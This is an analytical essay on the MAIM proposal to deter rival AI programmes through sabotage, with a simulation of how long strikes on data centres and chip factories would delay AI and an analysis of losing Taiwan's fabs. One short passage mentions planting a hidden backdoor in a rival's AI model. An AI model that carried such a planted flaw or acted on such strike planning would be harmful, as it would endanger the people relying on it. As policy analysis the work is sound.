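A government can only punish or prevent what it can detect, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a foreign state could judge how dangerous a rival's AI is. Foreign spies would have to judge this from a distance, and MIRI's essay says that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. The essay adds that a model can become much more capable after its main training, through further tuning or better software around it.

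Delaney thinks China would still see much of what American AI companies are doing, because its intelligence services are capable and the companies are unlikely to keep them out. He expects China to have more trouble interpreting what it learns. Influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might follow American progress closely and still be surprised by the result.

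Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections or ways of verifying where chips are. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, because a state can't make the threat unless it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell without the inspections the threat is supposed to win. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see, such as ordinary AI projects or other infrastructure, but that would look like blackmail and bring back the risks of punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja show that MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but they do not show that MAIM can work before that problem is solved.

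The main red line that Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", his term for fully automated AI research. Critics say that a country could approach it in steps so small that none would justify an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that the recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections. If it would be faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

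They also deny that a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where that threshold lies. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more careful because they do not know precisely what would get them shot down. In both examples, though, a serious violation would be obvious, as when a city loses its electricity. A laboratory that automates 60% of its research this year and 80% the next may never do anything that an outsider would call crossing a line.

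MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Other countries could watch for both, and an attacker would have more time to act. But the threat would then hold back much useful AI as well as dangerous AI. An agreement to draw the line there would also be much closer to Yudkowsky's moratorium than to the slow, supervised progress that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind.

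### Weak attacks and dispersed projects

MIRI's essay predicts that each of the main kinds of sabotage would slow a programme without ending it. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a saved version of the model. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to spread through many kinds of machine, belonging to different companies, before anyone switched them off. Missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough sites. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had watched, in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, even physical strikes never halted development. That is weak evidence, because the games were few and their results depend on the assumptions of the people who run them.

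In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja lower the standard, arguing that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival carries on. The threat might push the rival towards less dangerous methods of research. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on AI, and if it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than those of the original plan, in which the threat prevents the bid for dominance. They could also come too late. A country that has already used every measure short of war gains little from learning for certain that its rival is determined to win.

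Delaney mentions a form of sabotage that takes fewer resources. China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. If American commanders then refused to trust the model with military work, the United States would struggle to turn its lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage, even with every data centre intact. But such a claim might have less effect once engineers had checked the model or trained another under tighter security.

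Dispersal could make attacks even less effective. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a country could split training between many sites, move it after an attack or put it in protected buildings underground. Delaney later gave the counterargument that compute is still highly centralised and that moving or protecting it would take a lot of time and money. The follower might catch up with the leader in the meantime. Dispersal thus works better as a precaution than as an emergency measure, and a government that starts early could weaken the threat of sabotage before a rival makes it.

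For this reason, supporters of MAIM have to ask governments to remain vulnerable on purpose. Delaney writes that a government that preferred MAIM to a race would put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It would also stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing. These policies would be hard to defend to voters or to the companies that own the data centres. Weaker security would also let in criminals and smaller states.

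Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, propose nearly the opposite. Under their strategy, "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that can absorb an attack gives its rivals less reason to launch one. But rivals who fear American superintelligence would find a well-protected programme more frightening, and some might act before the protection was complete.

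### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war that nobody wanted. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

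Public opinion is another obstacle. Governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the danger, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They call a bid for total dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defence. They also warn that a weaker AI power such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader. They argue that frightened states will consider sabotage anyway, so the choice is between an organised system of threats and a disorganised one.

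Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American work by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as a prediction. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and causes a serious delay but the United States does not back down. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still expect the whole to fail. Delaney adds that an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, when deterrence would have failed for other reasons.

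### The CNAS study and its reception in China

The debate reached a wider public in August 2026, when CNAS, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is coming, though he does not predict it. He considers the choices each government would face while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it and when both do. He doubts that China is sprinting towards AGI and describes its approach as a messy, still-developing mix in which AGI is becoming more important but does not guide the whole field as it does in Silicon Valley.

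CNAS recommends that the United States open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with US allies, and make sure that AGI is on the agenda. The United States should also develop better ways to track progress and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first. CNAS also recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might use force against a Chinese AGI project.

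Stokes does discuss force as an option. In passages that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes, he writes that a state could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He places missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. TechRadar's headline presents this as a call to bomb China, and its article also describes him as treating AGI as inevitable. But at an online event about the study, Stokes did say that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

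Chinese media reacted angrily. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in a Communist Party newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS has close ties to American officials and warned that the think tank's ideas could become policy. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the news site Guancha (观察者网) whose headline calls the idea "reckless in the extreme", objected that a technology that does not yet exist had become a reason to attack Chinese civilian facilities.

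Neither commentary states government policy, and both respond to the idea of China as the target. They still suggest that the shared understanding MAIM requires is far off. For the threat to restrain a country without starting a war, its leaders would have to see a limited strike on a data centre as a response to their own project. Chinese readers are instead learning to see it as an attack on civilians by a country that wants to hold China back.

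### Talks as an alternative

The two governments have also begun to talk. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, the next exchange was due by November.

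An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident or a third party's attack for sabotage by its rival, but it would not by itself limit what either country builds. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that governments will accept inspections only under the threat of sabotage. The dialogue does not yet test that claim, because agreeing to talk is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Delaney also thinks that a lasting slowdown would require verification, since a country that could not check on its rival would be tempted to break the agreement first.

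## A simulation of how long strikes on computing would delay AI

Whether the threat of sabotage can restrain a country depends on how long a successful attack would delay its AI programme. Most writers on the subject do not try to calculate this delay. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* (2026), an essay that summarises a longer paper, does so by simulating kinetic strikes (physical attacks with missiles, bombs or drones) on American and Chinese compute. Even extensive strikes delayed AI development by only about one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario.

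People who disagree about MAIM advised the author. Delaney was a mentor, and Khoja and Abecassis gave comments. The code is public, and readers can try other settings in an interactive version.

### How the simulation works

The simulation's targets are measured in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a new method needs half as many calculations to match an old model, the same chips have twice the effective compute. The targets correspond to two of AI Futures Project's milestones: an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The defender wants to train a model with the target amount of effective compute, and the attacker wants to delay this.

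The simulation next forecasts how much physical compute each country will have. It takes worldwide growth from a forecast by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, and divides the total between countries and sites using Epoch AI's data on chip clusters and large data centres. These data are sparse for China, so China's share comes from two ChinaTalk articles: Aqib Zakaria's count of chips by source and Nick Corvino's cross-check. Corvino worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. His estimate was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Zakaria's figure, though he said his method was less precise and involved more guesswork.

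Together the estimates imply that China has about 14% of the world's compute. The author lowers this to 9% for the date of the strike, expecting China to have lost some of its legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access by then.

The author then estimates how fast methods improve, using a model from AI Futures Project in which that speed depends on compute. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and increasingly to run the AI systems that help design those experiments. Destroying chips therefore removes computing power at once and slows the search for more efficient methods. In an earlier article, the author argued that a model ten orders of magnitude (ten successive tenfold increases) beyond GPT-4 could easily match an expert virologist. Hardware will probably supply no more than three of the ten by 2030, so reaching that level by then would depend mostly on better methods.

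Research slows by a smaller percentage than the compute lost. Suppose, as an invented example, that its speed rises with the square root of compute. Losing half the compute then slows research by 29%, losing 90% slows it by 68%, and losing 99% slows it by 90%. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining speed by another 68%, so an attacker who can't destroy nearly all the compute misses much of the effect.

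Finally, the simulation removes some of the compute on a chosen date, recalculates everything and compares the new date of each milestone with the old one. Four settings vary: how much of the country's compute the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, whether the strikes continue, and whether the defender gathers its surviving compute into one project.

### What each kind of strike achieves

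The author sorts the attacks into minimal, medium and maximal strikes. The minimal kind comes in two versions.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centres | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against supply | The leading fabs and packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, which shrinks if the strike comes late |
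| Medium | Data centres and supply together | A peak delay not much longer, but the strike stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of the new compute each month | The longest delay |

Bombing data centres achieves little because most of the compute a country will own in a few years does not exist yet. Bombing the chip factories takes away that future compute. By the author's count, there are no more than ten or so leading fabs and plants for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Destroying them would probably remove over 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory and chipmaking machines escaped. Before the present AI race, Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that advanced fabs are so expensive and so vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists, that controlling them could postpone the software emulation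 of human brains. Gwern had global regulation in mind, which can last longer than the damage from a bombing raid.

In a maximal campaign, the attacker destroys the chip factories, which prevents most new chips from being made, and destroys most of the chips that are still made once they are installed. This is also the hardest campaign to carry out and to end with a peace settlement. The attacker has to keep finding and bombing new sites on a nuclear power's territory, month after month.

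### A toy version with invented numbers

A few lines of arithmetic reproduce most of this pattern. The example uses invented numbers and, for now, leaves out algorithmic progress. A country has 1 unit of compute, and without a war its stock would triple every year, reaching 3ᵗ units after t years. It needs 2 units to reach some milestone, and without a war it would have them after about 7.6 months.

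If an attacker destroys 90% of the stock on the first day, 0.1 remains, but the factories still add as much as before. The country reaches its target when

0.1 + (3ᵗ − 1) = 2

which happens after about 11.6 months, a delay of 4 months. If the attacker instead leaves the stock alone and cuts new supply by 90%, the equation becomes

1 + 0.1(3ᵗ − 1) = 2

and the country needs about 26 months, a delay of roughly 19. The table gives the delay in months for this target and for two others. Without an attack, the country would be about 25 months from a target of 10 and only one month from a target of 1.1.

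| Attack | Target of 10 | Target of 2 | Target of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock once | 1 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Cut new supply by 90% | 24 | 19 | 6.5 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both, plus 90% of every later addition | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The second row shows that attacks on chip supply cause less delay the closer a country is to its goal. A country two years away needs chips that nobody has made yet, so losing the factories delays it by two years, while a country one month away already has nearly all the chips it needs. Losing installed chips causes more delay as the goal approaches, though never very much by itself.

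The combined attack delays the country by 25 months, whatever target it is trying to reach, because it leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had at every later date, and a tenfold increase takes 25 months at this rate of growth. If the attacker also destroys most of the compute added later, the country is left with little more than a hundredth of what it would have had, which takes about twice as long to make up.

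In the simulation, even combined strikes cause shorter delays as superintelligence approaches. By then AI systems are speeding up research, so effective compute grows faster and a country makes up a given loss sooner. A country whose effective compute grew ninefold a year instead of threefold would make up a tenfold loss in under 13 months.

An attacker would therefore do best to strike years before the danger is clear, when there are fewer data centres to hit and the fabs still matter most. But a government is unlikely to bomb a nuclear power over a technology that may not arrive. By the time its spies have convincing evidence, the rival will have installed most of the chips it needs.

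### How the struck country could respond

The defender's quickest remedy is to take compute from other users. The simulation assumes that the government gives the country's leading AI company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later. The company then stops serving customers, which had taken 37% of its compute, and uses all its chips for research and training. In the simulation, doing this in the month of a medium strike almost cancels the strike's effect. After a minimal strike on the supply chain, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

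The toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the leading company owns 20% of the country's compute and uses 63% of that for research and training, so its AI project runs on 12.6% of the national total. Once the government intervenes, the project gets 90% of whatever compute is left. An attacker would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's compute before the project had less than it started with.

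| Attack | Delay to the leading project, target of 2 | The same, if the government centralises compute at once |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock once | 4 months | None, 6 months early |
| Cut new supply by 90% | 19 months | None, 7.5 months early |
| Both | 25 months | 4 months |
| Both, plus 90% of every later addition | 50 months | 25 months |

After an attack on chip supply alone, the project would stay ahead of its peacetime path for almost three years. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have this effect in the United States if it frightened the US government into giving one laboratory most of the country's chips.

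These gains depend partly on the assumption that a country pools its compute only after an attack. A government that had already pooled its compute could not use that step to offset its losses. China may reach that point before the United States, since CSIS expects Beijing to pool its chips. In the toy model, a medium strike on a country that had already pooled its compute would delay its AI programme by something like the full 25 months.

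Seizing nine-tenths of a country's compute within a month would also be extraordinarily hard to administer. The chips are spread across many sites and owners, and engineers who could use them for separate experiments might struggle to combine them in one large training run. Banks, hospitals and arms manufacturers would lose AI services during a war. The leading company would lose its revenue from customers and depend on the state. The simulated benefit is therefore probably close to the most that a defender could hope for, at least in the first months.

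### Why China would find it harder than the United States

The author considers an American strike on Chinese compute very difficult and a Chinese strike on American compute almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy more targets with forces less able than America's to operate far from home. By a conservative estimate, either side would have to destroy several dozen targets. Each might need several hits, because a large site has separate data halls and grid connections.

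Even that may be too few, because Epoch AI puts the American share of compute at 72% and the Chinese share at 10%. To draw level, China would have to destroy about 86% of American compute and lose none of its own. Destroying all 86 data centres that Epoch AI had mapped would remove only about 61% of the American total, even if every one were American. The author expects future compute to be more concentrated, which would help an attacker. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* also raises the possibility that much economic activity will come to depend on "a few dozen high-powered digital megacampuses", though it adds that sites inside large countries have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

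China could make up for having few missiles in range by hitting the factories that supply the United States with chips, but this would damage its own AI programme too. About two-thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count is imported chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI has documented the smuggling with interviews, sale contracts and photographs of the chips in China. If the factories stopped production, smugglers would have no new chips from them to bring in. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China would probably be further behind than before it attacked.

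An American attack would have the opposite advantage, because war would deprive China of the chips it rents abroad and interrupt the imports it would use to replace its losses. In the toy model, if the attacker destroys 90% of China's chips and China can add only a third of the new ones it had planned, roughly the share it makes at home, the delay rises from 4 months to about 13.

However, American planners would have trouble finding all the targets. China has spread its chips over many sites, and even the simulation relies on limited data about where they are. CSIS also expects Beijing to conceal its strengths and weaknesses in AI. Missing a few large sites would matter because research speed falls most steeply when destruction is nearly complete.

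### Which way the assumptions push the result

The simulation assumes that an attacker destroys 90% of a country's compute, however many targets that takes, and does not estimate how many missiles would get through. In a real attack, some missiles would miss and defenders would shoot down others, so the simulation overestimates the delay that any given attack plan would cause.

Most of the other simplifications probably make the estimated delay too short. The author expects a strike to scare off investors and insurers but assumes that the government pays whatever is necessary to keep construction on its original schedule. If it doesn't, recovery takes longer. Experience in the Middle East is mildly encouraging for the defender. Brookings notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres there in March 2026. Modern War Institute finds that security fears have not driven investors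 away entirely, and that the Saudi and Omani governments have committed to very large sites. A war that destroyed most of a country's compute would test investors' confidence much more severely. The simulation also doesn't allow for a frightened government building faster than planned, which would shorten the delay.

The forecast of growth in compute may be too high. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes a gap between what developers announce and what they deliver. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cites a similar forecast from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected limited power and possible shortages of grid equipment to delay 30% to 50% of the year's projects. Developers had planned to open 110 data centres in 2025, but 26% were late and developers quietly rescheduled another 10%.

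SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries, disputes the way people use such figures. Some of the missing capacity was never realistic, because newcomers had announced enormous sites before ordering the equipment with the longest delivery times. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus and said that the first 300 megawatts would open in 2026. A forecast based on chip production rather than such announcements is less affected when the projects fail. SemiAnalysis points out that it can take four years or more to go from buying land to delivering a data centre, so a country that lost its sites could not quickly replace them elsewhere.

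Every strike causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly, because the defender needs more time to replace what it lost. If compute doubled each year in the toy model instead of tripling, the combined attack would cause a delay of 40 months instead of 25. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for chip sales, the delay would be 30 months.

Software progress is the largest uncertainty. Suppose methods in the toy model also improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If methods keep improving at that pace after the combined attack, the delay is under 13 months. If the attack stops the improvement, the delay is about 29 months for a target of 2. The author's model falls between these cases, since losing compute slows research without stopping it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, argues that some advances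 in AI do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so it is hard to see how sabotage would stop them. This is a reason to lean towards the shorter delay.

The simulated delay could also be too short, for a technical reason. The conversion of algorithmic progress into effective compute assumes that a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one. Some methods may help only at large scale. A country that had lost its biggest clusters could not use these fully, so its effective compute would fall further than its count of chips suggests. The simulated delay would also be too short if automated research accelerated less than AI Futures Project expects. Each year of progress would then be harder to make up, although the rival would also gain less from being a year ahead.

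The simulation leaves out people and electricity. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale lists disrupting talent as a way to attack a rival's AI, alongside cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and interference with supply. A war that killed, conscripted or scattered researchers would slow software progress, an effect that counting chips misses. Attacks on the grid could idle undamaged data centres, and repairs would require some of the same transformers that developers are already waiting for. War would also harm ports, construction firms and tax revenues. The simulated delay is therefore too short for a long general war, perhaps by a wide margin, but these omissions matter much less for a brief attack on AI sites alone.

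The author also assumes that each country must make all its own progress. But a struck country could copy its rival, and Wildeford and Delaney think that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. A country that stole a model would not have to train it, but would still need chips to run it for millions of users or to train the next one. The simulation may therefore overstate the delay for the country that is behind. The leader has less to gain from theft, because its rival's models are usually worse than its own.

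The range of one to five years therefore probably overstates the delay from a limited, imperfect attack on data centres, but it could be much too low for a war that also wrecked the power supply and the economy.

### Other estimates and the value of the time gained

Astral Codex Ten offers a rule of thumb that ten times more compute is worth one to two years of progress. By that rule, a combined attack that left a country with a tenth of its expected compute would delay it by about one to two years. The toy model gives a similar delay of 13 to 25 months, depending on whether software improves steadily. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but both calculations rest on the same peacetime growth trends. The rule also describes an ordinary difference in resources and leaves out the disruption that an attack would cause.

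In his review for IAPS, Delaney counted a delay of only six months as success. A medium strike that got through would cause a far longer delay, provided that Washington did not respond by pooling its compute. A single strike on data centres might fall short of six months. Delaney mostly doubts that an attack would happen and get through, which the simulation does not address.

A two-year delay could still decide the race, because the American lead in models is only several months, but that depends on how much time the attacker also loses. The simulation does not include a case where each side strikes the other and both lose access to the same factories. The result would then depend on which country could rebuild and concentrate its compute faster, and the United States would start with several times as many chips.

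The author also doubts that the attacker could make good use of the delay. A government might strike because it feared what a victorious rival would do to it, but the attack would give that rival a reason to be merciless. It might also strike to gain time to make AI safe, but the defender would probably respond by scattering its projects among hardened sites, putting soldiers or intelligence officers in charge, and working first on whatever would defeat the next attack. Inspectors would then find the programme harder to monitor than before the attack.

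## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to each side

In the simulation, attacks on chip factories usually delayed AI for much longer than attacks on data centres. A war over Taiwan would shut down the most important of those factories even if neither government was thinking about AI. Both countries would keep the chips already installed on their own soil but lose most of the ones they expected to add. The effect on their rivalry would depend on which country was relying more on future chips and which could get them elsewhere sooner.

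### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips in the United States, and Huawei designs them in China. Most designers own no chip factory, or fab, and send their designs to TSMC, which builds up the circuits in hundreds of steps on silicon discs called wafers. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say TSMC has half of all ASML's machines. They add that the machines need so much upkeep that they might not run for even a day without skilled staff.

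The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage of any of the three can hold up the finished chip, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks them because demand for AI is straining their supply.

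| Step | Main suppliers | Effect of losing Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American firms, and Huawei in China | None directly |
| EUV machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | ASML could supply fabs elsewhere |
| Processors | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Most production stops |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Production continues if ships can still reach South Korea |
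| Advanced packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Most production stops |
| Servers | Taiwanese firms with factories in several countries | Assembly slows |

Server assembly also depends on Taiwan. CFR counts 150 partners there that contribute to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. A war with China would also cut off the supply of Chinese circuit boards, which chips are mounted on. China makes about half the world's supply, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several industries.

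Estimates of Taiwan's share of chipmaking differ because analysts count different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, put it at about 90% for the newest generation. A forecast reported by the Taipei Times (2025) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking, across chips of all generations, at about 73% in 2026. TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026).

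### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC is building a second base in Arizona. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described the opening of the first fab there as welcome but said the site was a long way from being able to replace Taiwan, because TSMC still had to train workers, obtain permits and bring in suppliers. A second fab should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). A third should make newer, denser 2-nanometre chips before 2030. *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a news report on the forum SemiWiki, says that TSMC wants the site to become a "gigafab" cluster, able to process more than 100,000 wafers a month. It also says that Intel is mass-producing chips in Arizona with its own most advanced process.

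Even a small part of that cluster could supply a lot of AI compute. A wafer has room for roughly 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. A fab that used 10,000 wafers a month for such processors would make about 7 million a year before discarding the faulty ones, equal to about two-fifths of the world's AI compute as Stanford counted it. But processors made in Arizona would be no use during a blockade if they had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and TrendForce reports that TSMC is still investing in advanced packaging there, along with several new 2-nanometre fabs. J. Travis Mosier, a former Commerce Department official quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026), expects TSMC to always keep its "crown jewels" on the island. Packaging might therefore limit American supply more than fabs would in the first year of a war.

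President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will make much difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage, citing shortages of labour and water.

China has gone further towards replacing foreign chips, mainly because it had to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports paused. That comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, which may make Huawei look stronger than it is. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's worldwide output, and Epoch expects the gap to widen if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. China's supply has not always been independent of Taiwan either. RAND describes a 2024 failure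 of the export controls meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using TSMC, and blames TSMC's poor checks on its customers.

### Four cases

A rough calculation shows how what happens to Taiwan's fabs would affect each country's compute. If the world has 100 units of AI compute when the crisis begins, Epoch AI's shares give the United States 72 and China 10, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Without a war, both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales.

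The wartime numbers are invented, with the published figures as a guide. Cut off from Taiwan, the United States adds 10 units in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, as Arizona and Intel expand. China adds 4, 5 and 6 units from its own factories. This slow growth follows from Epoch's forecast for Huawei without foreign memory, on the assumption that Nvidia would otherwise have grown as fast as the market. The four cases then differ as follows:

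- In a blockade, Taiwan exports nothing for a year. The fabs survive, and deliveries to both countries then return to the level originally planned.
- If the war destroys the fabs, Taiwan exports nothing for all three years.
- If China captures fabs that it cannot run, Taiwan exports nothing, but the equipment and staff help China's own factories add 2 extra units in the second year and 6 in the third.
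- Under a settlement, nobody fights and the fabs keep working. From the second year China can buy as many chips as the United States.

| Case | US, year 1 | China, year 1 | Ratio | US, year 3 | China, year 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 180 | 25 | 7.2 | 1,125 | 156 | 7.2 |
| Blockade for a year | 82 | 14 | 5.9 | 1,027 | 145 | 7.1 |
| Fabs destroyed | 82 | 14 | 5.9 | 142 | 25 | 5.7 |
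| Fabs captured but idle | 82 | 14 | 5.9 | 142 | 33 | 4.3 |
| Settlement | 180 | 25 | 7.2 | 718 | 563 | 1.3 |

After a year without Taiwan's chips, the United States still has more compute than when the crisis began, but less than half of what it had planned. Nearly nine-tenths of that compute comes from chips installed before the crisis. Those chips keep working, though the calculation ignores that some will fail and be hard to replace. Washington can easily locate them, because five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

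China could blockade Taiwan without landing troops, perhaps by announcing that its customs officers will inspect every ship. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks around the world to run out within weeks. It models a year-long blockade for simplicity but expects a real one to end much sooner, because either the other side would break it or China would give up. Fabs left idle by a lack of materials might then need months to resume exports.

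In the table, a blockade leaves both countries only about a month behind schedule by the third year, but this assumes the chip industry grows as if nothing had happened. If the blockade also delayed the industry's expansion by a year, both countries would be about a year behind, and the ratio would hardly change.

Taiwan is small and crowded, so Bloomberg Economics thinks that missiles aimed at military targets could hit fabs. Cyberattacks or cut cables could also disable the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. If the fabs were destroyed, the United States would have as much compute after three years as it would otherwise have had after nine months, which puts it 27 months behind. China would be 24 months behind.

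Those three extra months would be a noticeable loss for the United States, whose lead in models is only several months. But even if it added no chips for three years, it would still have nearly three times as much compute as China.

China might capture Taiwan's chip factories intact and still be unable to run them. TSMC depends on machines, chemicals and servicing from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on knowledge that its engineers have never written down. Yadav and Reason consider four ways for Taiwan and its partners to deny China the factories.

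Taiwan probably would not blow up its own fabs, since this would wreck its economy without stopping an invasion that Beijing wants for political reasons. Quiet sabotage is more plausible. With or without government orders, a technician could ruin the masks that carry a chip's pattern or dirty the mirrors inside an EUV machine. The head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau has suggested that captured fabs would not produce chips. Evacuating a critical few of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees would also stop production, but only if Taiwan held out long enough and knew whom to send.

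Foreign governments could withhold supplies, but Yadav and Reason doubt that sanctions on an economy as large as China's would last. Collins and Erickson similarly worry that if Beijing controlled the chips everyone needs, the countries that supply TSMC might prefer to do business with it. Captured fabs might then restart under Chinese ownership after a year or two.

Collins and Erickson describe how Beijing might get TSMC without a war. China would tighten a quarantine until Taipei gave in, then accept a deal that left the island nominally independent but handed TSMC to companies controlled by the Chinese state. They compare this with Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia. A milder deal might only loosen American export controls.

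The balance of compute would depend on how many of Taiwan's chips Beijing kept. If China's share of new chips doubled at America's expense, the United States would still have about three and a half times as much compute as China after three years. If Beijing kept most of the chips and the two countries' shares swapped, China would have about three times as much as the United States. This is the only one of the four cases in which China could plausibly overtake the United States within three years, and it involves no damage to either side's AI programme. Washington could respond by extending its export controls to the island, as Bloomberg Economics suggests it might after full unification, but that would cut off its own supplier.

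### How long a recovery would take

Published estimates of the time needed to replace TSMC range from under two years to well over a decade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, cites both extremes. The low estimate is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but the essay does not explain where that figure comes from. The high estimate is that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, because fabs in other countries also depend on Taiwanese materials and the world would have to train a new generation of engineers as well as build factories.

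Collins and Erickson fall in between. They estimate that new production lines would take at least two to three years to bring into service, even under an emergency programme. They consider five years more realistic, because the builders would also need supplies of wafers, gases and light-sensitive chemicals, and a workforce to match Taiwan's. They base this judgement on how long each part takes and do not model it.

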